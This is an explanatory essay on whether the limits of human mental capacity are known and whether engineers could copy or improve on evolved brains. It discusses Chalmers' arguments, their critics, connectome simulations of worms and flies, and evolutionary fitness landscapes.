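# Whether the limits of human mental capacity are known, and whether engineering can improve on evolved brains

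## The argument, the counter-claim and the terms they use

Human mental capacity is what people can perceive, remember, work out and understand. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether anyone knows its limits, and whether engineers could build a system that matches or exceeds it. One side argues that the brain is a physical mechanism that natural selection improved only in small steps, so engineers could in principle copy it and improve on it. The other side replies that nobody has defined the limits of the human mind well enough to say what an artificial mind would have to exceed.

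The modern argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning as premises and conclusions. One of his arguments starts from the possibility of copying a brain, and another from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence.

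### Neurons, selection and bits

The brain works through neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre of the neuron to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals across a gap a few tens of nanometres wide, and these make the next neuron more or less likely to send its own spike. The number of synapses differs between people and changes as they learn, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024), which estimates how much computer storage a map of every synapse in a human brain would need.

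Natural selection requires heritable variation, meaning differences between individuals that their offspring can inherit. Variants that help their bearers leave more offspring become more common over the generations. Biologists call an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations its fitness. A variant spreads because of its immediate effect on fitness, so a change that would help only in combination with ten others will usually disappear before the others arise.

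A bit is the information a person gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Each further bit halves the remaining possibilities, so *n* bits can identify one item among 2ⁿ. If the brain has 86 billion neurons, a number between 2³⁶ and 2³⁷, then 37 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Bits can be used to measure information in both brains and computers. According to a much-discussed estimate, people think at about 10 bits per second.

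### The argument in six steps

1. Human mental capacities depend on the brain, and the brain is a physical mechanism: a system of parts that interact according to physical law and together produce what the whole does.
2. What one physical process has produced, another physical process could in principle produce.
3. So engineers could in principle copy minds like ours.
4. Natural selection shaped brains by small steps, and towards fitness, not towards mental capacity. Human brains are therefore unlikely to be the best possible minds.
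5. Designers can reach designs that selection could not.
6. So designers could in principle improve on human minds.

Anyone who believes that something non-physical steers human behaviour will reject step 1 and need not consider the rest of the argument. Step 2 is only the claim that minds can come about in some way other than birth and growth. Any other way might still be slow, require a lot of resources or be beyond human power.

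Step 4 has two separate reasons for its conclusion. The first is that evolution changes designs in small steps. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) describes how evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, though a larger set of changes might make it better. The second reason is that evolution selects for reproduction rather than mental capacity. A larger brain needs more food, so where food is scarce, animals with less capable brains that use less energy can leave more offspring. This is a trade-off, where gaining more of one useful property means losing some of another.

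How much it matters that evolution selected for fitness depends on the capacity in question. Remembering where food grows must have served fitness fairly directly, so selection would have favoured the same improvements as a designer. Formal mathematics and reading are different because, as Bostrom and his co-authors note, there has been little selection for them specifically. This step of the argument is also only a claim about likelihood. Chalmers allows that humans might already be at the top of the scale of possible intelligence, or at a local maximum with no easy path upwards, though he finds neither idea very plausible.

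Step 5 rests on two advantages that designers have. They can start from a goal, work backwards to the changes it requires and make them all at once, so the intermediate stages need not work. They can also use materials that living things do not make, such as high-performance silicon chips, which Bostrom and colleagues say evolution could probably never have produced to assist neurons. Step 6 needs the further claim that some of the designs within a designer's reach are better minds and not merely different ones. Bostrom and colleagues are cautious about this claim for living brains. Attempts to enhance complex systems that people poorly understand often fail or backfire, so they ask of every proposed enhancement why, if it is beneficial, we have not already evolved it.

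### Copying, improving and how soon

The argument has two conclusions, and either could be true without the other. Copying a brain, or emulating it, means reproducing its internal processes in another medium closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, so a perfect copy of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess. Chalmers argues more generally that, past a certain stage, emulating brains more accurately does not produce more intelligent systems. A copy might still help, because engineers could run it on faster hardware, run many copies together or experiment with changes to it. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. If improving on a brain means building a system that outperforms human brains at a stated mental task, a faster copy would be an improvement at any task with a deadline, but the gain would come from the hardware.

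A better mind does not have to resemble a brain. A pocket calculator has nothing like a neuron in it, yet it does long division faster and more reliably than any person. Someone can therefore think the brain is far too intricate to copy and still accept that designers could improve on human minds. It is also consistent to expect a successful copy one day but doubt that anything much better than a human mind is possible.

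A simulation can behave like an animal without being a copy of it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three co-authors (2026) connected the wiring map of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically. Since no fly has a worm's nervous system, the realism came from the training, and the team calls the result biologically meaningless.

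Both conclusions also include the words "in principle", meaning that no law of nature stands in the way. They don't cover dates or costs. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that a perfect model of the human neurocognitive system is impossible. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) uses the distinction between principle and practice to reply that they show a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

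The practical obstacles are large. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any organism's brain at once. Estimates of what is feasible can change quickly, though. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping the connections among the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay whose author spent a year studying the subject, estimates that the same job would take about five years and $100 million after advances in microscopy, neuron labelling and automated tracing. The author expects that a human brain will probably run on a computer in the next few decades, but not in the next few years. Steps 1 to 3 would be just as sound if this forecast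 were wrong by centuries.

### The counter-claim

The weaker form of the counter-claim is that we cannot say where the limits of human mental capacity lie. The stronger form adds that we therefore cannot say that a machine could pass them.

The weaker form has considerable support. The philosopher Colin McGinn (2025), in *Limits of Intelligence*, asks whether a mind could know about space without being in space, or about arithmetic without being subject to it, and finds no clear criterion for what a given knower can know. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the mind. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, distinguish the bare brain from the brain with aids such as writing, mathematics, computers and other people. They observe that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.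 We can therefore infer little about what a laboratory can find out from a limit on what one person can hold in mind. They see no discrete limit for people working together with such aids.

None of this affects steps 1 to 3, because whoever copies a brain closely enough copies its limits too, whether or not anyone knows what they are. The weaker form does matter for step 4, because without a measure of human limits nobody can say how far human brains fall short of the best possible. But it does not show that there is no shortfall, since step 4 rests on how selection works, not on a measurement of human ability. The weaker form is also a problem for step 6, because "improve" means little until someone names a task and a human level to compare with. Chalmers answers a related worry, that "intelligence" may not refer to a single property, by comparing systems on one specific capacity at a time.

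The stronger form is aimed at step 6 itself, and its weak point is the inference marked by "therefore". Comparing a machine with humans requires only an upper bound on human performance, not the exact limit. For example, people can be sure that a racing car is faster than any human runner could ever be without knowing the shortest time in which a human could run 100 metres. So the stronger form has force only for tasks where no useful upper bound exists, and whether one exists depends on the kind of limit at issue.

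### Three kinds of limit

A performance limit is the best observed human performance at a task under stated conditions. For example, Guinness World Records' *Most decimal places of Pi memorized* reports that Rajveer Meena, blindfolded, recited 70,000 decimal places of pi in nearly 10 hours on 21 March 2015. If all ten digits are equally likely, each carries about 3.3 bits, so 70,000 digits carry about 233,000 bits, or 29 kilobytes, about the size of a plain text file of 5,000 words.

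A record of this sort sets only a lower bound on what people can do. The previous record holder, Chao Lu, recited 67,890 places in 2005. Science News' *Pi master's storied recall* reports that Lu had learned to link pairs of digits with images of people and objects and made up stories from them, each covering 500 to 1,000 digits. His record thus reflects technique and a great deal of practice as well as memory. The observed best also depends on whose verification is required. In 2006 Akira Haraguchi recited 100,000 places before witnesses in Tokyo, but Guinness had not verified the attempt when The Christian Science Monitor's *Sure, a computer can calculate trillions of pi's decimals* described it.

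A capacity limit is the most that the brain's physical machinery could store or process, whether or not anyone ever reaches it. According to Nowinski, the arrangement of synapses determines the limits of individual mental capacity, so counting synapses is an obvious place to start. The counts vary widely. A standard textbook gives about 100 trillion for the whole brain, while another source that Nowinski cites gives 150 trillion for the neocortex alone (the brain's folded outer layer). Published figures range from 30 to 138 billion neurons (the upper figure is the sum of the highest counts for each region) and from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying the two, and halving the product because each synapse joins two neurons, gives between 15 trillion and roughly 2,000 trillion synapses.

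Even the familiar figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a study of four male brains, a sample so small that the true average for men could plausibly be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on five female brains and found an average between 61 and 73 billion. Direct inspection has so far covered only a tiny part of the human brain. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) mapped one cubic millimetre and found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

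Estimating the brain's capacity from a count of synapses requires a figure for how much each synapse can store. If each held one bit, an assumption used here only for illustration, the lowest count would give about 1.9 terabytes, some 65 million times the information in Meena's 70,000 digits. Much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and keeping the body running, so not all of that space would be available for memorizing pi. Still, the gap shows that a performance limit reveals little about a capacity limit.

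A limit in principle is something that no human could do or understand, however much time, training and help they had. The usual example comes from McGinn's 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn argues that some natural property of the brain explains how it gives rise to consciousness, but that human minds are closed to that property and so will never understand the true theory of how brains produce experience.

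McGinn concedes that the long failure to find such a theory is suggestive but hardly conclusive, and the example remains a conjecture. Neither a record attempt nor a count of synapses could settle it. The stronger counter-claim is most likely to hold here, if it holds anywhere. A machine that passed such a limit would have a theory that people could test by its predictions but could not understand. They would have no obvious way to tell whether the theory was permanently beyond them or only very hard.

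## Whether the brain is a mechanism that could be copied

Chalmers sets out the argument for copying a brain as three premises and a conclusion. In this argument "AI" means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.

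"Before long" means within centuries, so the conclusion goes further than steps 1 to 3 of the six-step argument, which set no date. Disasters, lack of interest and deliberate bans are among the things that might prevent the predicted outcome. Chalmers treats these separately because they would stop people from using an ability, not from having it.

### The support for each premise

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that every other organ appears to be a mechanism, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain.

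The second premise rests on the claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes (the behaviour of particles and molecules) as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating them is enough to emulate any machine. Simulating every molecule in a brain would take an impractical amount of computing power, so researchers hope that a coarser level of detail, such as neurons and synapses, will do, but nobody knows whether it will. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls this a strictly empirical question and lists hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things a copy might also need. Chalmers adds that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit to its progress.

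The third premise is close to true by definition. An emulation reproduces at least the approximate patterns of the original's behaviour, so a successful emulation of an ordinary brain would behave roughly as an ordinary person does. Chalmers counts anything that behaves this way as AI.

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not wholly mechanical. This objection depends on a strong form of dualism, associated with Descartes, in which something non-physical affects the brain and so affects behaviour. If conscious experience is non-physical but makes no difference to what the brain does, a physical copy would behave just as the original does. Even if the strong form is true, copying would fail only if engineers could neither emulate nor create the non-physical part. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism but thinks there is little evidence for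 the strong form. He concedes that the matter is not entirely settled while we know so little about the brain and consciousness.

### Thought without rules, behaviour without understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the 1960s and 1970s in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programs of that period stored knowledge as logical statements and drew conclusions by explicit rules. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, agree with Dreyfus that this approach was bound to fail, because only a tiny fraction of our mental activity results in thoughts we can put into logical form. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but could not write down rules for doing it.

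This is a good objection to writing a mind out as a list of rules, but a copied brain would not need such a list. Its program would follow rules about voltages and synapses, and the ability to recognise faces would come from the simulated neurons, as it does in a living brain. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus can accept that the brain is a mechanism that works through networks of simple units instead of symbols, and that engineers can build such networks too. Chalmers gives a similar reply to Roger Penrose, who denies that the brain works by algorithms but accepts that it is a physical system.

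John Searle and Ned Block raise a different doubt, that a system could behave like a person without understanding anything. In Searle's best-known example, published in 1980, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer messages in Chinese. The answers would pass for a native speaker's, although the person understands none of them. Searle extended the example to copied brains by having the person instead operate water pipes and valves that match the neurons of a Chinese speaker, connection for connection. He thought there would still be no understanding anywhere in the room. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the next line.

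Block's machine reproduces behaviour but none of the brain's internal processes, so it is not a copy of a brain. Searle's water pipes do reproduce those processes, which makes them the more serious challenge. They do not challenge the first premise, though, because Searle himself, as Rapaport notes, described our bodies, including our brains, as machines.

Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the brain's understanding and consciousness. But his argument doesn't depend on that belief, because he stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. He reasons that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. The stipulation sets Searle's objection aside without refuting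 it, so someone who hopes to survive as a computer program still needs an answer to Searle. But the objection doesn't affect whether engineers could match people at mental tasks, because mathematicians could use a correct proof of a theorem even if a system of water pipes produced it.

### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith reject the second premise. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, though they deny that it is a machine. Their argument has two steps:

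1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model systems of this sort mathematically in a way that allows them to operate inside a computer.

They link the steps by arguing that engineers could emulate a system in software only if they had a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They hold that no such model of a complex system is possible, and conclude that the brain cannot be copied in software. They apply the same conclusion to animals, and say that no machine will ever reach the general cognitive performance of a crow.

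Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are hard to predict because they are non-ergodic (averaging their behaviour over time and space loses information) and non-Markovian (what happens next depends on more than the last step or two). Their main example is conversation. The meaning of a remark can depend on something the speakers said an hour earlier, and no collection of past conversations covers every turn a new one might take. They say an approximate model would also fail, because its errors grow exponentially.

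They use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They compare hopes for a new kind of mathematics that would overcome the difficulty to hopes for a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility. He points out that Turing's result has a proof. Turing assumed that a program of the required kind exists and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about brains. They argue that each known method of modelling fails, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no adequate method will ever be found. A survey of known methods cannot rule out unknown ones. Rapaport also quotes the textbook on complex systems that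 Landgrebe and Smith rely on most, which describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

His other reply is that AI needs only a functional equivalent of the brain, not a perfect model of it. A functional equivalent is a system that gives suitable outputs for the same inputs by whatever method. The outputs do not have to match any particular person's, because people differ in intelligence and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. People also get by with incomplete models of the world and make inexact predictions, so it is unclear why a machine would have to do better to count as intelligent.

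Functional equivalence is enough for building a mind, but a system that gets human results by different processes is not a copy of a brain. Copying therefore needs its own answer to the point about growing errors, and weather models suggest one. Two runs of a weather model that start from slightly different conditions will soon produce rain on different days, yet both can continue to produce realistic weather. Similarly, a copied brain might soon have different thoughts from the original without thinking any less well. Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour, so this kind of divergence does not matter to him. It would matter if small errors pushed the copy into something like a seizure. Simulations of small brains can test whether this happens, and at least one has had a similar problem, described below.

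### Whether the argument blocks other routes

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about emulation, they must also assume that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to build a machine that equals human intelligence before they can conclude that no machine could.

This is the weakest part of their case. Evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model. Chalmers lists artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as alternatives to emulation, though he doubts that direct programming will succeed. In machine learning, engineers write a procedure that adjusts a system in response to data, and they don't need to predict what the finished system will do. Rapaport objects that the premise treats "brain", "neurocognitive system" and "intelligence" as the same thing. Whether intelligence requires a brain is one of the questions AI researchers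 are trying to answer.

Landgrebe and Smith discuss alternatives to emulating the brain. They call the Go-playing program AlphaGo a stunning achievement but say that its method works only in confined settings with complete rules, and that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Chatbots that can hold long conversations on almost any subject are strong evidence against this last claim. Their developers trained them on text, without emulating a brain. So even if the argument from complexity is sound, it rules out only copying brains in software and doesn't affect steps 5 and 6 of the six-step argument, which concern better designs.

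### The worm

Most attempts to copy a brain start from a wiring diagram, or connectome, which maps every neuron and synapse. To make one, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* was the first animal to have a complete wiring diagram of its nervous system. The worm is about a millimetre long, and its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published the diagram in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the diagram contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical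 connections between cells. It combined pieces of several worms.

Forty years later, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, produced a simulated worm that could crawl but could not find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels (the protein pores that carry a neuron's electrical current), so the project had to estimate the rest from other species. Signals also ran only from the simulated neurons to the simulated body, so the simulated worm could not react to its own movements.

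BAAIWorm, a simulation from 2024, sends signals both ways, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail. But its makers checked their models of single neurons against electrical recordings from only five cells. The wiring diagram does not contain the properties of the synapses, so they used an optimisation program to find properties that gave realistic activity overall.

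A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues, described in the report, shows why the wiring diagram was not enough. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules, and according to the report no simulation includes them. A further problem is that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

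The history of attempts to emulate the worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone does not make a copy, but it is weaker evidence against copying in general, because the missing quantities are physical ones that biologists have started to measure. Sceptics often cite the worm, and an essay on the State of Brain Emulation 2025 website summarises their objection that nobody can hope to copy something bigger while there is still no convincing digital worm. The essay answers that researchers now have far better data than when such projects began. The worm may also be an unusually hard case for its size, because most of its neurons do not send spikes and it relies heavily on signals that bypass synapses.

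### The fly

In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned this diagram into a working simulation of 127,400 neurons (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024).

In the simulation, each neuron has a voltage. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on the chemical the firing neuron releases, which software predicts from the microscope images. Between inputs, a neuron's voltage gradually returns to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The team took almost all the numbers from earlier work and adjusted only one, the amount by which a single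 synapse changes the voltage.

They tested the simulation on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at a moderate rate, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run out of 100. They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the simulation and, using light, in living flies. The simulation correctly predicted whether the fly would extend its proboscis for 101 of the 106 types. Of the 11 types it predicted would cause extension, 10 did, and of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. It identified only three of the five types that earlier experiments had shown to be necessary for feeding.

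Some of the simulation's errors seem to come from features of living brains that it leaves out. Every neuron in the simulation is silent until something activates it, whereas many neurons in a living brain are active all the time. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the simulation cannot show one neuron starting a behaviour by switching off another that was suppressing that behaviour. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why it failed to predict the effect of a cell type called Phantom. The simulation also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. It missed the role of another cell type, Usnea, in feeding. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, living flies behaved as they do when the cells are silenced, which suggests that Usnea works through chemicals that the simulation omits.

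In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, made a much bigger claim. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, disputed this in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It says the walking and grooming in the company's video were routines already programmed into the virtual body, which the simulated brain merely switched on and off. Even random signals could make such a body appear to behave like a fly. The foundation argues that the right test is whether the simulated neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

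The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* contrasts a copy of a person's brain with a language model trained on their diary. The model might imitate the person's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary does not mention, it would probably make something up. A true copy of the brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, designed a better test of what the wiring contributes. They used a diagram that covers a female fly's nerve cord as well as her brain, with 172,433 cells and 35.7 million synapses, and kept all of Shiu's settings. They put the network in a simulated body and released it in nine arenas that contained 32 odour sources behind various walls. The simulated flies reached 95 percent of the sources. When the team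 rewired the network so that every neuron had the same number of connections but different partners, the flies reached only 18 percent. When the team replayed the original flies' leg commands with the senses switched off and the starting direction turned by 30 degrees, the flies reached 2 percent.

Tuthill and three co-authors note that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring in their worm-driven fly, since all the learning took place in the program that drove the legs. That objection does not apply to Minnick's simulation, which has no trained parts. The difference between 95 and 18 percent in the comparison with the rewired network must therefore come from the wiring.

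The wiring makes only a modest contribution to navigation, however. A hand-written rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and determines which way to turn. The network supplies the strength and direction of the response, in effect how attractive the odour is. The body model supplies the stepping pattern, which the network's leg signals adjust. When the team removed the mushroom body, the part of the insect brain that handles learned responses to smells, the flies stopped approaching odours. When the team replaced the missing signal with a constant, the flies reached every source again. The wiring thus produces a reliable signal to approach, but the experiment does not show that it can compute a route.

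Other groups are working on the same problem. *The cyborg fly* (2026) cites at least three simulations of the fly's brain and nerve cord from 2026. Computing power is no obstacle at this scale, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip.

### What wiring diagrams lack

The diagrams do not record how strong each synapse is. Simulations usually assume that two neurons with twice as many synapses between them have twice the influence on each other, but the real strength also depends on where the synapses are and which receptor molecules they contain. Minnick and colleagues found that wrong strengths can badly distort a simulation. In a living fly, 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body neurons that represent smells, respond to a given odour. In the simulation, 68 percent responded to each of two test odours and kept firing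 after the odour had gone. This kind of runaway activity would be a problem for a copied brain. The team traced it to a loop between two groups of neurons and corrected it by reducing one class of synapse to 15 percent of its assumed strength.

Even the number of synapses is uncertain. The diagram that Minnick's team used has about a fifth as many outgoing synapses per Kenyon cell as an earlier map of the fly brain. Such diagrams often omit electrical connections altogether. In the team's simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off did not activate its motor neuron until the team added an electrical connection by hand.

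Electron microscope images also contain very little information about which neuromodulators a neuron releases or responds to. Some of these chemicals act within seconds and others over hours, and they can make the same circuit behave differently when an animal is hungry, frightened or asleep. A simulation built only from the images therefore has a single fixed state and cannot reproduce these differences.

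A wiring diagram also lacks the rules by which synapses change as an animal learns. It records the wiring at the moment the brain was preserved, and a copy with fixed synapses could not learn anything new. Minnick's team added a rule, known from experiments with flies, that a dopamine signal weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body. After training that paired the signal with an odour, none of the 20 simulated flies reached the source of the odour, and they turned away from it. But in the uncorrected network, flies learned the same avoidance even when the signal came without any odour, because too many Kenyon cells were firing all the time and the flies had nothing to associate the signal with. After the team corrected the synapse strengths, only paired training produced the avoidance, so a correct learning rule is not enough if the synapse strengths are wrong.

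### From a cubic millimetre to a whole human brain

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, in a map published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is almost as many neurons as a whole fly brain has, and ten times as many synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain. Work on a human sample of the same size as the 2025 mouse sample, taken from the temporal cortex, is at an earlier stage. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

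*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online summary of that report, gives approximate neuron counts for five species. The last column of the table divides 86 billion by each count.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Extent of the map | How many times more neurons a human has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 6,200 | Whole nervous system | 290 million |
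| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Not yet counted | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | 860,000 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | Whole brain and nerve cord | 610,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 523 million in the mapped piece | About 0.2 percent of the brain | 1,200 |
| Human | 86 billion | 150 million in the mapped piece | About a millionth of the brain | 1 |

No one has emulated any of these animals completely and faithfully. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal" emulation as the least accurate simulation that still counts as an emulation. It must include nearly all the neurons, use an accurate wiring diagram, distinguish different types of cell and run at the timescale of spikes. They put the fly's neurons at 140,000, and Shiu's simulation includes about 91 percent of them. That would pass the 90 percent threshold for a "whole brain" in the full report but not the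 95 percent threshold in the online summary, so even experts who work together have not settled on a threshold.

Cost is one obstacle to mapping a human brain. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. If the price fell again by the same factor, the total would be about $52 billion, which is within reach of a large government programme. These figures are rough, because human neurons are larger and more intricate than a fish's and take more work to trace.

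Storage is another problem. Photographing a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce between 1 and 2.8 zettabytes of data, depending on whether each point in the image takes up one byte or two. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. Compression can reduce such image data by a factor of up to 128. A human-scale simulation would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion calculations per second. Supplying the memory and moving data between processors quickly enough is harder than doing the calculations. Research groups have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons and without a real human wiring diagram.

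The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. It bases this on the same report, so it adds little independent support to that report's forecasts. Chalmers needs a much weaker premise, because he allows centuries.

The hardest problem may be measuring what living neurons do. Researchers can take as long as they need to map a brain's wiring, because the tissue is dead and chemically preserved, but they have to record activity in a living brain. The best recordings cover roughly half the neurons of a worm, 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about 1 percent of a mouse's neurons. According to the report, physical constraints will probably keep single-neuron recordings of whole mammalian brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. It therefore proposes studying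 small animals whose wiring and activity can both be measured, learning how to infer one from the other, and applying the results to larger brains. One promising technique, expansion microscopy, makes preserved tissue swell so that an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses, and it also lets researchers label the proteins in them. Nobody yet knows how to infer a neuron's behaviour reliably from its structure, even in the worm, but anyone copying a human brain would have to infer most of its synapse strengths and learning rules this way.

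## What natural selection optimises and where it falls short

A faithful copy of a brain would have all the shortcomings of the original. Step 4 of the six-step argument holds that there are shortcomings to find, because natural selection improved brains only locally and only for fitness. People who say this may mean any of three things:

- Our ancestors reached a local optimum, although a better design exists further away.
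- Our ancestors had not even got that far, and small improvements were still spreading or had yet to appear.
- Selection raised fitness, and the fittest brain is not the one that thinks best.

How an engineer could improve the brain depends on why selection fell short. If the brain is stuck at a local optimum, the engineer would have to make several changes at once. If selection is just slow, a single change could help, and some people may already carry it. If the brain that is best for survival and reproduction is not the best at thinking, the engineer could improve thinking with a change that selection would have removed.

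### A search by small changes

Natural selection is a search without a plan. Errors in copying DNA, known as mutations, supply new variants in every generation. Selection never compares the present design with designs that no living organism has.

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured this search as movement over a landscape. Each point stands for a genotype, a particular set of genetic variants, and genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours. A point's height is the fitness of organisms with that genotype. A population climbs when a fitter neighbour replaces the genotype that most of its members have. A genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a peak, or local optimum, and the less fit genotypes between two peaks form a valley. Wright worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026)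 reviews what biologists have since learned about such landscapes.

The picture is misleading in one respect, because a walker on a hill has few directions to choose from and a genotype has many. A stretch of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 neighbours, since each letter can change to any of three others. If fitness values were random, only one genotype in 3,001 would be a peak. Real fitness values are not random, but the calculation shows why a population that is blocked in one direction may still climb in another.

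If every mutation had the same effect regardless of which others were present, the fitness landscape would have a single peak, and a population could reach it by adding helpful mutations in any order. If every mutation makes some difference to fitness, a second peak can exist only if some pairs of mutations reverse each other's effects, as when each is harmful alone but helpful when the other is present.

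Biologists can now measure small fitness landscapes. In 2006 Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a gene that protects the bacterium *E. coli* from an antibiotic. Together, the five mutations make the gene's enzyme highly effective. They could arise in 120 orders, but resistance increased at every step in only 18 of them. Selection could therefore reach the best combination, though by few of the possible routes.

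Newer experiments cover hundreds of thousands of variants, and some weaken Wright's worry. The landscape of one bacterial enzyme has many peaks, but the same very large set of starting genotypes has uphill routes to all the high peaks. A population may still not take such a route. In simulations of evolving two-dimensional shapes called biomorphs, 68 percent of runs stopped on a local peak, and the other 32 percent were still moving among equally fit variants after a million steps.

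All these landscapes describe single genes, molecules or computer models. Srivastava and colleagues think there are still too few detailed landscapes to support general conclusions about nature, and nobody has measured one for anything as complicated as a brain. Brains probably have features stuck at local optima, but we can't tell from the measured landscapes how much better the higher peaks would be.

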